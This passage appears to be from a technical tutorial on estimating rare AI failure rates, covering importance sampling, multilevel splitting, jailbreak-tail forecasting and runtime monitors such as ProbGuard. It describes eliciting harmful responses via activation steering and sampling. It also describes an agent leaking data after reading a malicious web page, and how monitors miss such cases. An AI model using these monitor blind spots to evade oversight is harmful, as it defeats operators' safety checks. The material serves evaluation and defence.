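For the triage flag rate of 3.3%, 1,000 simulated patients give a standard error of about 0.57 percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as many patients. The formula for the standard error doesn't include the number of inputs, so sampling can also handle missing values in a live request, as long as they are easy to draw given the evidence. A model that runs in a microsecond can try 1,000 random completions in a millisecond, whether 3 or 300 readings are missing.

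For rare failures, the error relative to P matters more than the absolute error. It is about 1/√(nP), where nP is the expected number of failures in the sample, so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If one response in a million fails, the operator needs about 100 million samples, which would take more than three years to collect at one response per second.

A test that finds no failures still gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is P, the chance of seeing no failure in n samples is (1 − P)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when P is about 3/n. Zero failures in 10,000 samples therefore give a 95% upper limit of about 3 in 10,000. A service with a million requests a day could pass this test and still fail about 300 times a day.

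These formulas require independent samples. Suppose the hospital estimates its flag rate from 1,000 logged visits, but 100 patients made ten visits each, and the correlation between two visits by the same patient is 0.5. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large as it would be for independent visits, so the true standard error is 1.3 points, while the formula still gives 0.57. The operator can't detect this error from the formula's result, but can find it by computing a flag rate for each patient and measuring how much those rates vary. The formulas can also understate the standard error when test prompts are rewordings of a few jailbreaks.

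### Importance sampling

Plain sampling spends most of its runs on cases that don't fail. Importance sampling draws inputs from another distribution q, called the *proposal*, under which failures are more common, and corrects for the change with weights:

$$P=\sum_x p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[\varphi(x)]=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\varphi(x)].$$

The operator draws n inputs from q, gives each failing input the weight p(x)/q(x) and every other input the weight zero, and averages the n weights. The average is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability under p if q can produce every failing input that p can.

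If q makes all eight inputs to the triage model equally likely, a quarter of the simulated patients get a flag. A flagged patient with a fever has weight 0.0219 / 0.125 = 0.175, and one without has weight 0.0111 / 0.125 = 0.089. With 1,000 patients, the standard error is 0.19 percentage points, compared with 0.57 for plain sampling, which would need about 8,500 patients to match it.

A bad proposal can be much worse than none. Suppose an engineer assumes that urgent patients almost always have a fever, and gives a fever to 99.9% of the simulated patients. As before, half have low oxygen and half have high lactate. Patients with low oxygen and high lattate but no fever have a weight of 44, and in 78% of runs with 1,000 patients, none appears. In those runs, the estimate is about 2.2%, with an apparent standard error of 0.12 percentage points, although the true rate is 3.3%. If one such patient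 appears, the estimate rises to 6.6%, and that patient accounts for two-thirds of it.

An operator should therefore check how much of the estimate comes from the largest weight. The operator can also average the weights of all the samples, including those that don't fail. This average should be close to 1. In a run where every patient had a fever, it would be 0.35. But this check can't detect a missing failure mode that has a probability of one in a million under p, because leaving it out barely changes the average.

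### Harmful responses to a single prompt

Importance sampling can also account for the randomness in a language model's responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first measured how much a test with one response per prompt can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks to five small open-weight models and used an automatic judge to grade the responses. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response.

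| Model | One response, using the likeliest token at each step | 10,000 random responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. A judge that misgraded one harmless response in 10,000 would label at least one response harmful for 63% of requests, even if the model never produced a harmful one. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that this judge misgrades harmless responses less often than that, at least for Olmo.

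To avoid drawing 10,000 responses per request, Angell and colleagues built a proposal from the model itself:

1. Find a direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless examples, and add it while the model runs. This technique, called activation steering, makes harmful responses more likely.
2. Bring the steered model closer to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities, by switching back to the original after the first few tokens, or both.
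3. Use a tenth of the requests to choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point.
4. Draw responses from the result, and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal.

The weight of a response is a product of one ratio per token, so it can vary enormously for long responses. Switching back to the original model early helps because every later token has a ratio of 1. Mixing the original into the proposal at each token ensures that the proposal can produce every response the original can, but the weights can still be large. If the original has a 10% share, each ratio can be as high as 10, and twenty tokens could give a weight of 10²⁰. One remedy is to draw whole responses from the original 10% of the time and compute the weights for that mixture, which caps every weight at 10.

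For most requests, 1,000 responses from the proposal gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the original model. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 are enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. The evidence is weakest for those rare cases. At that rate, 10,000 responses from the original model contain about one harmful response, so the reference value is very uncertain.

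Like BEAVER, the method needs the model's token probabilities, but it also needs the activations. Its estimates also have a narrow scope, since Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

### Estimating when an event will happen

For questions about sequences, a proposal can be built from the query. To estimate the chance that event A first occurs at step K, Boyd and colleagues sample sequences from the model, ruling out A before step K and forcing it at step K. At each step, they set the probabilities of forbidden events to zero and rescale the rest. Each sequence's weight is the product, over all steps up to K, of the total probability the model gave to the allowed events.

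For the agent with a constant 1% chance of sending data outside the network, this method needs only one sequence to estimate the probability that the first occurrence is at step 10. Every sequence has the weight 0.99⁹ × 0.01, which is the exact answer. Plain sampling would need about 11,000 sequences for a relative error of 10%. In a real agent, the probabilities depend on the history. If the chance of sending data outside the network at step 10 were 0.1% after half of the sampled histories and 1.9% after the other half, this method would need about 80 sequences for the same error.

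The saving disappears if almost all of the risk comes from a rare history. Suppose one history in 1,000 includes a web page with a malicious instruction that makes the agent certain to leak data at step 10, and the chance of a leak at that step is 0.01% in all other histories. The true probability of a leak at step 10 is then 0.11%. A run of 100 sequences has a 90% chance of missing the malicious page and giving an estimate of 0.01%, with no sign of the error in the weights.

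Boyd and colleagues also tried beam search, which keeps only the most likely partial sequences at each step and adds up the probabilities of those left at the end. The sum is a lower bound on the true probability, like BEAVER's. Their hybrid method runs beam search first, then excludes the sequences it found from the proposal distribution and uses importance sampling to estimate the total probability of the rest.

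The tests covered product reviews, app use, online courses and Shakespeare's text, with vocabularies of 29 to 98 events and questions about 3 to 11 steps ahead. All the methods were allowed the same number of model calls per query, from about ten to about a thousand. The hybrid had the lowest median error on all four datasets. Beam search got worse quickly as the number of steps ahead increased, except on app use, where a few sequences have most of the probability.

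GPT-2, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, was much harder for beam search. On questions four steps ahead, with about 1,000 calls, beam search had a median error of 82% of the true value, compared with 13% for importance sampling. Importance sampling's advantage over plain sampling shrinks as the horizon grows, so these results don't show that it would work for an agent that takes hundreds of steps. For horizons beyond four steps, Boyd and colleagues had to use a very long importance-sampling run in place of the true value. If the proposal missed a whole class of sequences, both that run and the one being tested could have missed it.

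An operator can reuse the same samples for several horizons. Sequences drawn for "A first occurs at step 20" exclude A from every earlier step, so their first nine steps are also valid samples for "A first occurs at step 10". The model already computes the chance of A at step 10 while generating these sequences, so one run can give estimates for every step up to 20. The hybrid can't do this directly, because removing sequences changes the proposal.

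### Rare outputs over random inputs

When the uncertainty is in the input, importance sampling has to search for inputs that cause the failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this problem. It uses transformer language models with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions that draw every token independently, such as random English words or random hexadecimal strings. The task is to estimate how often a particular token is the model's most likely next token.

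For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities, then selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could make about 65,000 model calls per target, too few for plain sampling to find the target token in most cases.

They tested two forms of importance sampling. One samples each position's token independently, using gradients (how much the target's score changes when an input token changes) to make tokens that raise the score more likely. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score. It can therefore find tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

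Two other methods extrapolate from ordinary inputs and don't need to observe any failures. The simpler one records the gap between the target's score and the highest competing score, fits a normal curve to the gaps, and computes how often the gap would reach zero. The estimate depends heavily on the tail shape assumed. If the gap averages five standard deviations below zero, a normal curve gives a probability of one in 3.5 million. A Student-t curve with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, gives one in 1,500 for the same mean and standard deviation.

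Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works with the model's last internal activations. It splits each activation into a part along a direction that makes the target token more likely and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. From 65,000 activations it makes about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. The estimate is correct only if the two parts are independent, but QLD just makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

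Wu and Hilton scored each estimate P̂ with the Itakura–Saito loss, P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1, where P is the true probability. The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table gives average losses, and lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
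| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and the random walk had the advantage on the largest model, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. None of the methods was very accurate. A loss of 1.48 is equivalent to making every estimate about four times too low or about eleven times too high.

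When Wu and Hilton gave QLD far more samples, its accuracy stopped improving before it matched that of importance sampling. More samples reduce random error but not the error from a false assumption, so an estimate that stabilizes as the sample grows may still be wrong.

They remain interested in extrapolation because a search for failing inputs can be hopeless even when the probability of failure is easy to work out. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the hash as random gives its probability.

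### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It needs a score s that rises as an input gets closer to failure, and a series of thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_k, where reaching the last one means failure. Then

$$P=P(s\ge L_1)\times P(s\ge L_2\mid s\ge L_1)\times\cdots\times P(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}).$$

If each factor is 0.1, six stages are enough for a one-in-a-million failure. With independent samples at every stage, a relative error of about 10% would require 5,400 samples per stage, or 32,400 in total instead of 100 million.

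Independent samples are hard to get at the later stages. The usual method copies the samples that pass a threshold and moves each copy at random, rejecting any move that falls back below the threshold. If the moves are too few or too small, the copies remain almost identical and the later factors are based on only a few of the original samples. Repeated runs then give very different answers, or all miss a kind of failure that starts with a low score.

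Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Random moves are awkward in text, because changing one token can change everything, so their method, GA-AMLS, moves through the model's last activations instead:

1. Run the model on about 65,000 random inputs, save the activations, and fit a heavy-tailed distribution to them.
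2. Take 2,000 activations, and score each by how far the target token is ahead of its strongest competitor.
3. Set the threshold so that 40% pass, and copy these until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy up to 900 times, using the fitted distribution to keep the activations realistic and rejecting moves below the threshold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the threshold reaches zero, where the target token wins, and multiply the pass rates.

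A one-in-a-million target takes about 15 rounds, or about 27 million moves. Each move uses only the end of the network, but an estimate for the two-layer model still took 408 seconds. The two forms of importance sampling took 72 and 132 seconds, and QLD took 1.3 seconds.

The method estimates a probability under the fitted distribution, so the estimate will be wrong if the distribution's tail is wrong. The clearest case was the hexadecimal strings, on which Parulekar and Liu tried several tail shapes for 12 target tokens. None of the estimates were more than 1,000 times too low with the heaviest tail, compared with 8% with their default, a Student-t curve with five degrees of freedom, and 92% with a normal curve. The method may also visit some activations that no possible input could produce.

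Parulekar and Liu checked whether too little movement could explain the worst estimates. The scores became nearly unrelated to their earlier values after about 9 to 13 moves, far fewer than 900, so a wrong tail is the more likely cause. When they repeated the estimates five times, differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors, so an operator who reran the method would get nearly the same wrong answer.

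### How scoring changed the ranking

Parulekar and Liu also argue that the earlier evaluation was flawed. Importance sampling often finds no failing input for the rarest targets and returns an estimate of zero, which makes the Itakura–Saito loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each method's estimates x with axᶜ + b before scoring them, using the true probabilities to choose a, b and c. This turns zeros into a small number fitted to the true probabilities, and can also correct a method whose estimates are consistently too high or too low. An operator can't make this adjustment because it requires the true probabilities, which the operator is trying to estimate.

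Their replacement, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, scores the raw estimates:

$$L(P,\hat P)=P^{\alpha-2}\int_{P}^{\hat P}\frac{t-P}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The integral adds up a penalty from the true probability P to the estimate P̂. The loss is lowest when the two are equal, so a method gains nothing by distorting its estimates. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With the factor in front, an error by a given ratio produces about the same loss for common and rare events. The user chooses α according to which errors matter more. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low produces about the same loss as one ten times too high. At α = 2, with ε set to zero, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalizes underestimates more than overestimates.

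Here are the average losses for the four-layer model:

| Method | Equal penalties (α = 1.5) | Underestimates cost more (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 707 | 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 380 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 47 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 28 | 4,547 |

Importance sampling has gone from best to worst, mainly because of its estimates of zero. With equal penalties and the paper's ε, an estimate of zero incurs a penalty of about 1,065 when the true probability is one in a million, while an error by a factor of ten incurs about 3. The averages for importance sampling are therefore a poor measure of its accuracy when it does find failures, and they fall steeply if ε is larger. An operator can treat a zero as "no failing input found" and try something else, so the new ranking probably underrates importance sampling, just as the old one overrated it.

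QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets, while GA-AMLS is usually closer to the truth but sometimes far too low. QLD is therefore the better choice when underestimates do more harm than overestimates, so an auditor looking for a catastrophic failure might prefer it. A team that has to investigate every alarm might prefer GA-AMLS.

The true probabilities are also uncertain, because even 4.3 billion runs produce only about four cases of a one-in-a-billion output, which gives a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu excluded the targets with the fewest cases, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently under equal penalties, but it still did better when they gave rarer targets more weight. Nobody has tested whether these results, which come from models with at most four layers, hold for the much larger models that companies deploy.

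### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A developer who has tested 1,000 prompts may want to know what will happen with 100,000. Jones and colleagues forecast this from the elicitation probabilities of the tested prompts, the chance that each one produces the unwanted behaviour. They convert each probability P to a score ψ = −ln(−ln P). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score becomes roughly a straight line at the high end:

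$$\ln(\text{share of prompts with a score above }\psi)\approx a\psi+b.$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose the top 1% of prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and the top 0.1% have at least 0.001. Between these two points, −ln P falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have an elicitation probability of about 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%.

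Jones and colleagues tested this with 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. Most of the experiments defined the behaviour as a particular harmful answer, or a keyword within it, because its probability can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities. This makes the forecasts easy to check, but a real user could get the same information from answers worded differently.

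Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the factor-of-ten result, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. These forecasts can help a developer decide which behaviours to investigate first, but a low forecast shouldn't be the only reason to release a model.

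The forecast also assumes that the worst prompts in deployment belong to the same tail as the worst in the test. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses a trick that always works. A test with 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing it, but it will probably appear among 90,000 deployment queries. Fitting the line to different halves of the test set shows how much the forecast depends on a few prompts, but it can't reveal a trick that isn't in the test set.

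Risk depends on the number of queries as well as on the worst prompt. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%. Jones and colleagues call this the *aggregate risk* and compute it by drawing elicitation probabilities from both the test results and the extended tail.

### Practising on failures that can be counted

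An operator can first test a rare-event method on a more common failure. Wu and Hilton, and later Parulekar and Liu, chose their methods' settings using tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, which plain sampling can measure. An operator could similarly use both importance sampling and plain sampling to estimate the rate of a violation that occurs once in 1,000 responses. If the two estimates disagree, the operator shouldn't trust the method for anything rarer.

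Agreement is weaker evidence, because the tail can change shape where failures are too rare to count. Comparing methods that tend to make different errors therefore helps. Importance sampling usually underestimates the failure probability when it misses a way to fail, while QLD overestimated it on this benchmark. If both estimates are near one in a million, that figure is more credible than it would be from either method alone. If they are one in a billion and one in 10,000, the operator should plan for the higher figure and use the remaining budget to search for a failing input.

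## Running the inference while the system operates

An offline estimate gives the same failure rate for every run of an agent. A live monitor uses the new evidence that each step provides about how a particular run is going. It repeatedly updates its probabilities for the system's hidden state, computes the chance of reaching an unsafe state, and intervenes if that chance exceeds a threshold.

### From one observation to an alarm

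Suppose an agent tidies a company's files. While it runs, it is either in a normal state or in a risky one, in which it has misread its instructions. The monitor can't see which. It can see when the agent finishes ("done") or deletes a protected file ("unsafe"), and either event ends the run. At each step the agent moves between states with these probabilities:

| From | To normal | To risky | To unsafe | To done |
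|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Risky | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The chance of ever reaching the unsafe state is called a *reachability probability*. From any state, it is the average of the chances from the possible next states, so

$$h_N=0.7\,h_N+0.1\,h_R,\qquad h_R=0.3\,h_N+0.4\,h_R+0.2.$$

In the first equation, the chance from normal is a third of the chance from risky. Substituting this into the second equation gives chances of 0.4 from risky and 0.133 from normal.

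The monitor also needs a *belief state*, the probabilities it assigns to the possible hidden states. Suppose the agent's log marks a step as unusual 15% of the time in the normal state and 70% of the time in the risky state. After an observation z, the new belief is

$$b'(s')=\frac{P(z\mid s')\sum_s b(s)\,P(s'\mid s)}{\sum_{r}P(z\mid r)\sum_s b(s)\,P(r\mid s)}.$$

A new run starts in the normal state. One step later, the agent is still running and the log marks the step as unusual. The weight for the normal state is 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105, and the weight for the risky state is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The risk is therefore 0.6 × 0.133 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.24.

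With a threshold of 0.2, the monitor raises an alarm. A monitor that kept only the most likely state would classify the agent as normal, report a risk of 0.133 and raise no alarm. In this example, the risk crosses 0.2 once the risky state's probability reaches 25%, well before that state becomes the most likely.

If the operator lets the agent continue, the risk falls to 0.17 if the next step looks ordinary and rises to 0.31 if that step is also unusual.

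The time horizon matters as much as the threshold. The risk of 0.24 covers the rest of the run, but the chance of a violation at the next step is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the chance within three steps is 0.15. A threshold of 0.2 would raise no alarm for either shorter horizon.

The reachability probabilities depend on the model of the agent and not on the evidence, so the operator can do most of the work in advance by solving the equations and storing one number per state. While the system runs, the operator only needs to update the belief and compute one weighted sum. With 1,000 hidden states, the update takes at most about a million multiplications, or roughly a millisecond on an ordinary processor.

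### ProbGuard

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, applied this procedure to household agents and self-driving cars. They simplified it by treating the current state as known, so there is no belief to update. The method works as follows:

1. Experts write yes/no conditions that matter for safety, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each situation becomes a list of answers, called an abstract state.
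2. The operator records runs of the agent and counts how often it moves from one abstract state to another. These counts give the transition probabilities of a Markov chain.
3. During a live run, the monitor finds the current abstract state and computes the probability that the agent will stay safe. It intervenes if this probability is below a threshold θ.

In one learned chain, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off moved to the state with the stove on in 31 of 184 transitions, or 17%. For household agents, the method adds one to the count of every physically possible transition, so that those that never occurred in the recordings don't get probability zero.

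Some rules have a time limit, such as stopping within ten seconds of a yellow light. The method handles these by adding a countdown to the state. The countdown starts when the condition occurs, resets if the car responds, and leads to a violation state if it runs out.

The driving tests used Apollo, a driving system that contains neural networks but no language model. The monitor gave some warning in all seven test scenarios, each of which ends in a collision or a traffic violation. The false-alarm rates come from separate safe drives.

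| Threshold θ | Alarm when risk exceeds | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 0.01 s | 6.2 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.01 s | 9.3 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.77 s | 15.8 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The longest warning without false alarms was 15.84 seconds, but at the same threshold three of the seven scenarios had less than a second of warning, which is too late for most interventions. The 38.66-second warning came from a setting that raised an alarm on every safe drive, so it carries almost no information. The 0% false-alarm rate is also uncertain because the safe drives covered only six scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, zero alarms in six trials is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 39%.

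Wang and colleagues compared ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier tool that measures how close the car is to breaking a rule. At the threshold that gave no false alarms, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver's most sensitive setting in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. They give no false-alarm rates for REDriver, so the comparison doesn't show which tool is better.

The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. When the monitor raised an alarm, it either halted the agent or added to the agent's prompt a warning that listed the rule at risk, the current state and the evidence.

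| Response to an alarm | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Halting the agent at the strictest threshold cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed only about one task in ten. Warning the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion, which was better on both measures than halting at a threshold of 0.5. Warning still left one run in seven unsafe, so an operator whose agent could do irreversible damage would need a stronger safeguard as well.

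Computing the probability from scratch took 430 milliseconds per decision for the household agent. Storing the answers for every abstract state reduced this to 5–8 milliseconds for the smallest chains and less than 50 milliseconds for chains with 32 states. In the driving tests, each check took about 100 milliseconds, the length of one Apollo control cycle. Wang and colleagues suggest checking once every ten cycles, which could delay a warning by up to a second, and some warnings give less than a second's notice.

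### What the abstraction can miss

The monitor treats two situations as the same abstract state if every condition has the same answer in both. In the stove example, the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on. The conditions are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. An agent that has been away for one minute is therefore in the same state as one that has been away for nine, and the monitor gives them the same risk. A condition such as "away for more than five minutes" would separate them, but each new yes/no condition can double the number of states that the recorded runs have to cover.

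A condition that nobody thought of is a bigger problem. Suppose one agent in 100 has read a malicious web page and will certainly leak data, while each of the others has a 0.1% chance of leaking data. If none of the monitor's conditions covers reading such a page, the monitor estimates a 1.1% risk for every agent, so no threshold can separate the dangerous agent from the other 99.

Wang and colleagues prove that the learned chain becomes accurate with enough runs, assuming that the future depends only on the current abstract state. The proof doesn't cover errors from a poor choice of conditions. The tested monitors also learned from 30 runs per task or scenario, which is far too few for the guarantee. An error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would take 185 to 1,016 runs for a single driving property. If 3 of 30 runs end in a violation, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 27%.

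A warning can also make the model out of date. The chain describes an agent that nobody interrupts, and an agent that has just read a warning may behave differently. Risk estimates computed after the first warning are therefore less reliable than the estimate that triggered it.

### Choices without probabilities

A monitor sometimes has to allow for choices that nobody can assign a probability to. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) gives the example of a plane about to land while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. The plane's sensors report the vehicle's position with known error rates, but there are no data on what the driver will decide. A *Markov decision process* can represent both the sensor errors and the driver's decisions because it adds choices without probabilities to a Markov chain. The monitor calculates the risk for whichever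 choices make it highest, given the observations so far.

Belief updating becomes much harder because every possible choice leads to a different belief, and the monitor has to keep them all. Junges and his co-authors construct models with 2n + 1 states that require 2ⁿ separate beliefs, so a model with 61 states requires more than a billion. Dropping states with small probabilities to save memory isn't safe, because a later observation may be possible only in a dropped state.

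An alternative method processes the whole observation history at once. It makes a copy of the model for each observation so far and sends any path that contradicts an observation back to the start. It then finds the choices that make the unsafe outcome most likely. This takes polynomial time, but the combined model grows with every observation.

They tested both methods on eight models with 1,001 to 377,101 states, using 50 simulated histories of up to 500 observations and allowing one second per update. Belief tracking, with unnecessary beliefs removed, finished every history for four models and none for two. The history method finished at least 45 of the 50 histories for seven models but only 11 for the eighth, where a faster solver finished all 50. Updates that met the limit usually took a few hundredths of a second. That is fast enough for a landing plane or an agent that acts every few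 seconds, if someone has written an accurate model of the system.

### Learning a cautious model

In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn a range for each transition probability from simulated runs, rather than assuming the probabilities are already known. The monitor then reports the highest risk under any model within those ranges.

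For the file-tidying agent, suppose the chance of moving from risky to unsafe is between 0.1 and 0.3, and the chance of finishing makes up the difference. The reachability probability from risky is twice the chance of moving to unsafe, so it lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and the probability from normal lies between 0.067 and 0.2. After one unusual step, the risk is between 0.12 and 0.36, and a cautious monitor reports the upper bound, 0.36. But it also reports 0.2 at the start of every run, which is already at the alarm threshold, so wide ranges reduce missed alarms but cause more false ones.

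The learning method counters this by collecting more data where it would most narrow the range of reported risk. In one test, it produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two-thirds as many states. On a typical benchmark, a model that learned a single value for each probability underestimated the risk for almost half of the histories, while the model with ranges almost always overestimated it. With ranges, each estimate took 20 milliseconds instead of 1.8, and learning took about two minutes instead of nine seconds.

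The ranges protect against having too little data, but not against leaving out part of the state. When Skurka and colleagues hid some of the variables in a board-game test, even the cautious monitor underestimated the risk of some histories. Large models also caused problems. Every method's estimates were far from correct on a model with 10,760 states, and learning a model with 21,520 states didn't finish within 12 hours.

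### Setting the threshold from costs

A threshold should depend on what each mistake costs. Let r be the risk, C_miss the cost of a violation and C_false the cost of halting a run that would have stayed safe. If halting always prevents the violation, it has the lower expected cost when (1 − r) × C_false is less than r × C_miss, which means

$$r>\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

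A threshold of 0.2 is therefore right when a violation is four times as bad as a needless halt. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 0.09. The file-tidying agent starts every run with a risk of 0.133, so in that case the company shouldn't run it at all.

The formula compares halting now with never halting. A monitor that checks again after the next step can also wait for more evidence, which sometimes justifies a slightly higher threshold. But waiting after one unusual step carries an 8% chance of an immediate violation.

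The household results allow a similar calculation that doesn't assume the monitor's probabilities are accurate. Halting at θ = 0.3 instead of using no monitor loses about 0.9 completed tasks for each unsafe run prevented. Raising θ from 0.7 to 0.9 loses 3.8 completed tasks for each additional unsafe run prevented. The strictest setting therefore makes sense only if an unsafe run is worse than losing about four completed tasks.

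A small risk of harm from each action can add up to a large risk over a whole run. If every action has a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance of harm within 25 actions is 93% (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*). In the paper's simulations, the agent still came to harm often when a safeguard knew the true probabilities and blocked only actions with more than a 10% chance of harm.

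### Checking the probabilities against outcomes

The cost formula only works if the risks are accurate. If a monitor reports a risk of 24% for each of 200 runs and nobody intervenes, 48 of them should end in a violation, give or take 12. A monitor whose probabilities match the observed frequencies in this way is *calibrated*.

A monitor that reported 0.133 at every step of every file-tidying run would be calibrated, because it would be right on average, but it would be useless for deciding when to halt. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise). It depends on both calibration and how well the monitor tells safe and unsafe runs apart, and lower scores are better.

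Interventions make both checks harder, because the operator never learns what would have happened in a halted run. The operator can first run the monitor in a simulator or on low-stakes tasks, recording its alarms without acting on them. In live use, the operator could ignore a small random share of alarms, but only where a violation would do little damage.

Wang and colleagues describe ProbGuard's estimates as well calibrated but don't compare them with observed frequencies. The false-alarm rates give reason to doubt the calibration. If the estimates were accurate, at least half of the alarms raised at a 50% risk threshold would be followed by a violation. For 75% of safe drives to raise such an alarm, at least 43% of all drives would then have to end in a violation, which might be true of a stress test but not of ordinary driving.

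### Testing for change without raising too many alarms

A monitor that was accurate last month may be inaccurate today because the incoming cases have changed. A daily statistical test can check for this, but repeated testing produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 days is 99.4%.

A *sequential test* limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator looks. The hospital can run one on its triage model without any labels. It expects to flag 3.3% of arrivals, and would expect 5.6% if the share of severe patients doubled to 20%. The score starts at 1. Each flagged patient multiplies it by 5.6/3.3 = 1.70, and each unflagged patient multiplies it by 94.4/96.7 = 0.976. If the input distribution hasn't changed, the average multiplier is exactly 1, as in a fair bet. A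 gambler making fair bets has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever having 20 times the starting money. So if the hospital raises an alarm when the score reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole life of the system. If the share of severe patients has doubled, the alarm goes off after roughly 450 arrivals on average.

This test shows that the inputs have changed but not whether the model now performs worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that operators should ignore harmless changes and raise an alarm only when errors increase by more than a chosen tolerance. Their method needs true labels for at least some cases, although the labels can arrive late and in batches. It works in three steps:

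1. Compute an upper bound on the original error rate from labelled data collected before deployment.
2. After each new label, compute a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment. This bound has to hold at all times simultaneously.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

The triage model makes an error on 8.5% of arrivals, counting both missed severe patients and needless flags. With 2,000 labelled patients, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 11.5% on this error rate. Adding a tolerance of five percentage points puts the alarm level at 16.5%.

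Suppose a faulty analyser raises the error rate to 25%. A single test planned in advance would need about 260 labels to detect this. A simple way to allow continuous checking is to give the t-th check a share 1/(t(t + 1)) of the permitted error probability, since these shares add up to 1. The lower bound on the error rate then passes 16.5% after about 1,250 labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter bounds that adapt to how much the errors vary, so their method would usually need fewer labels.

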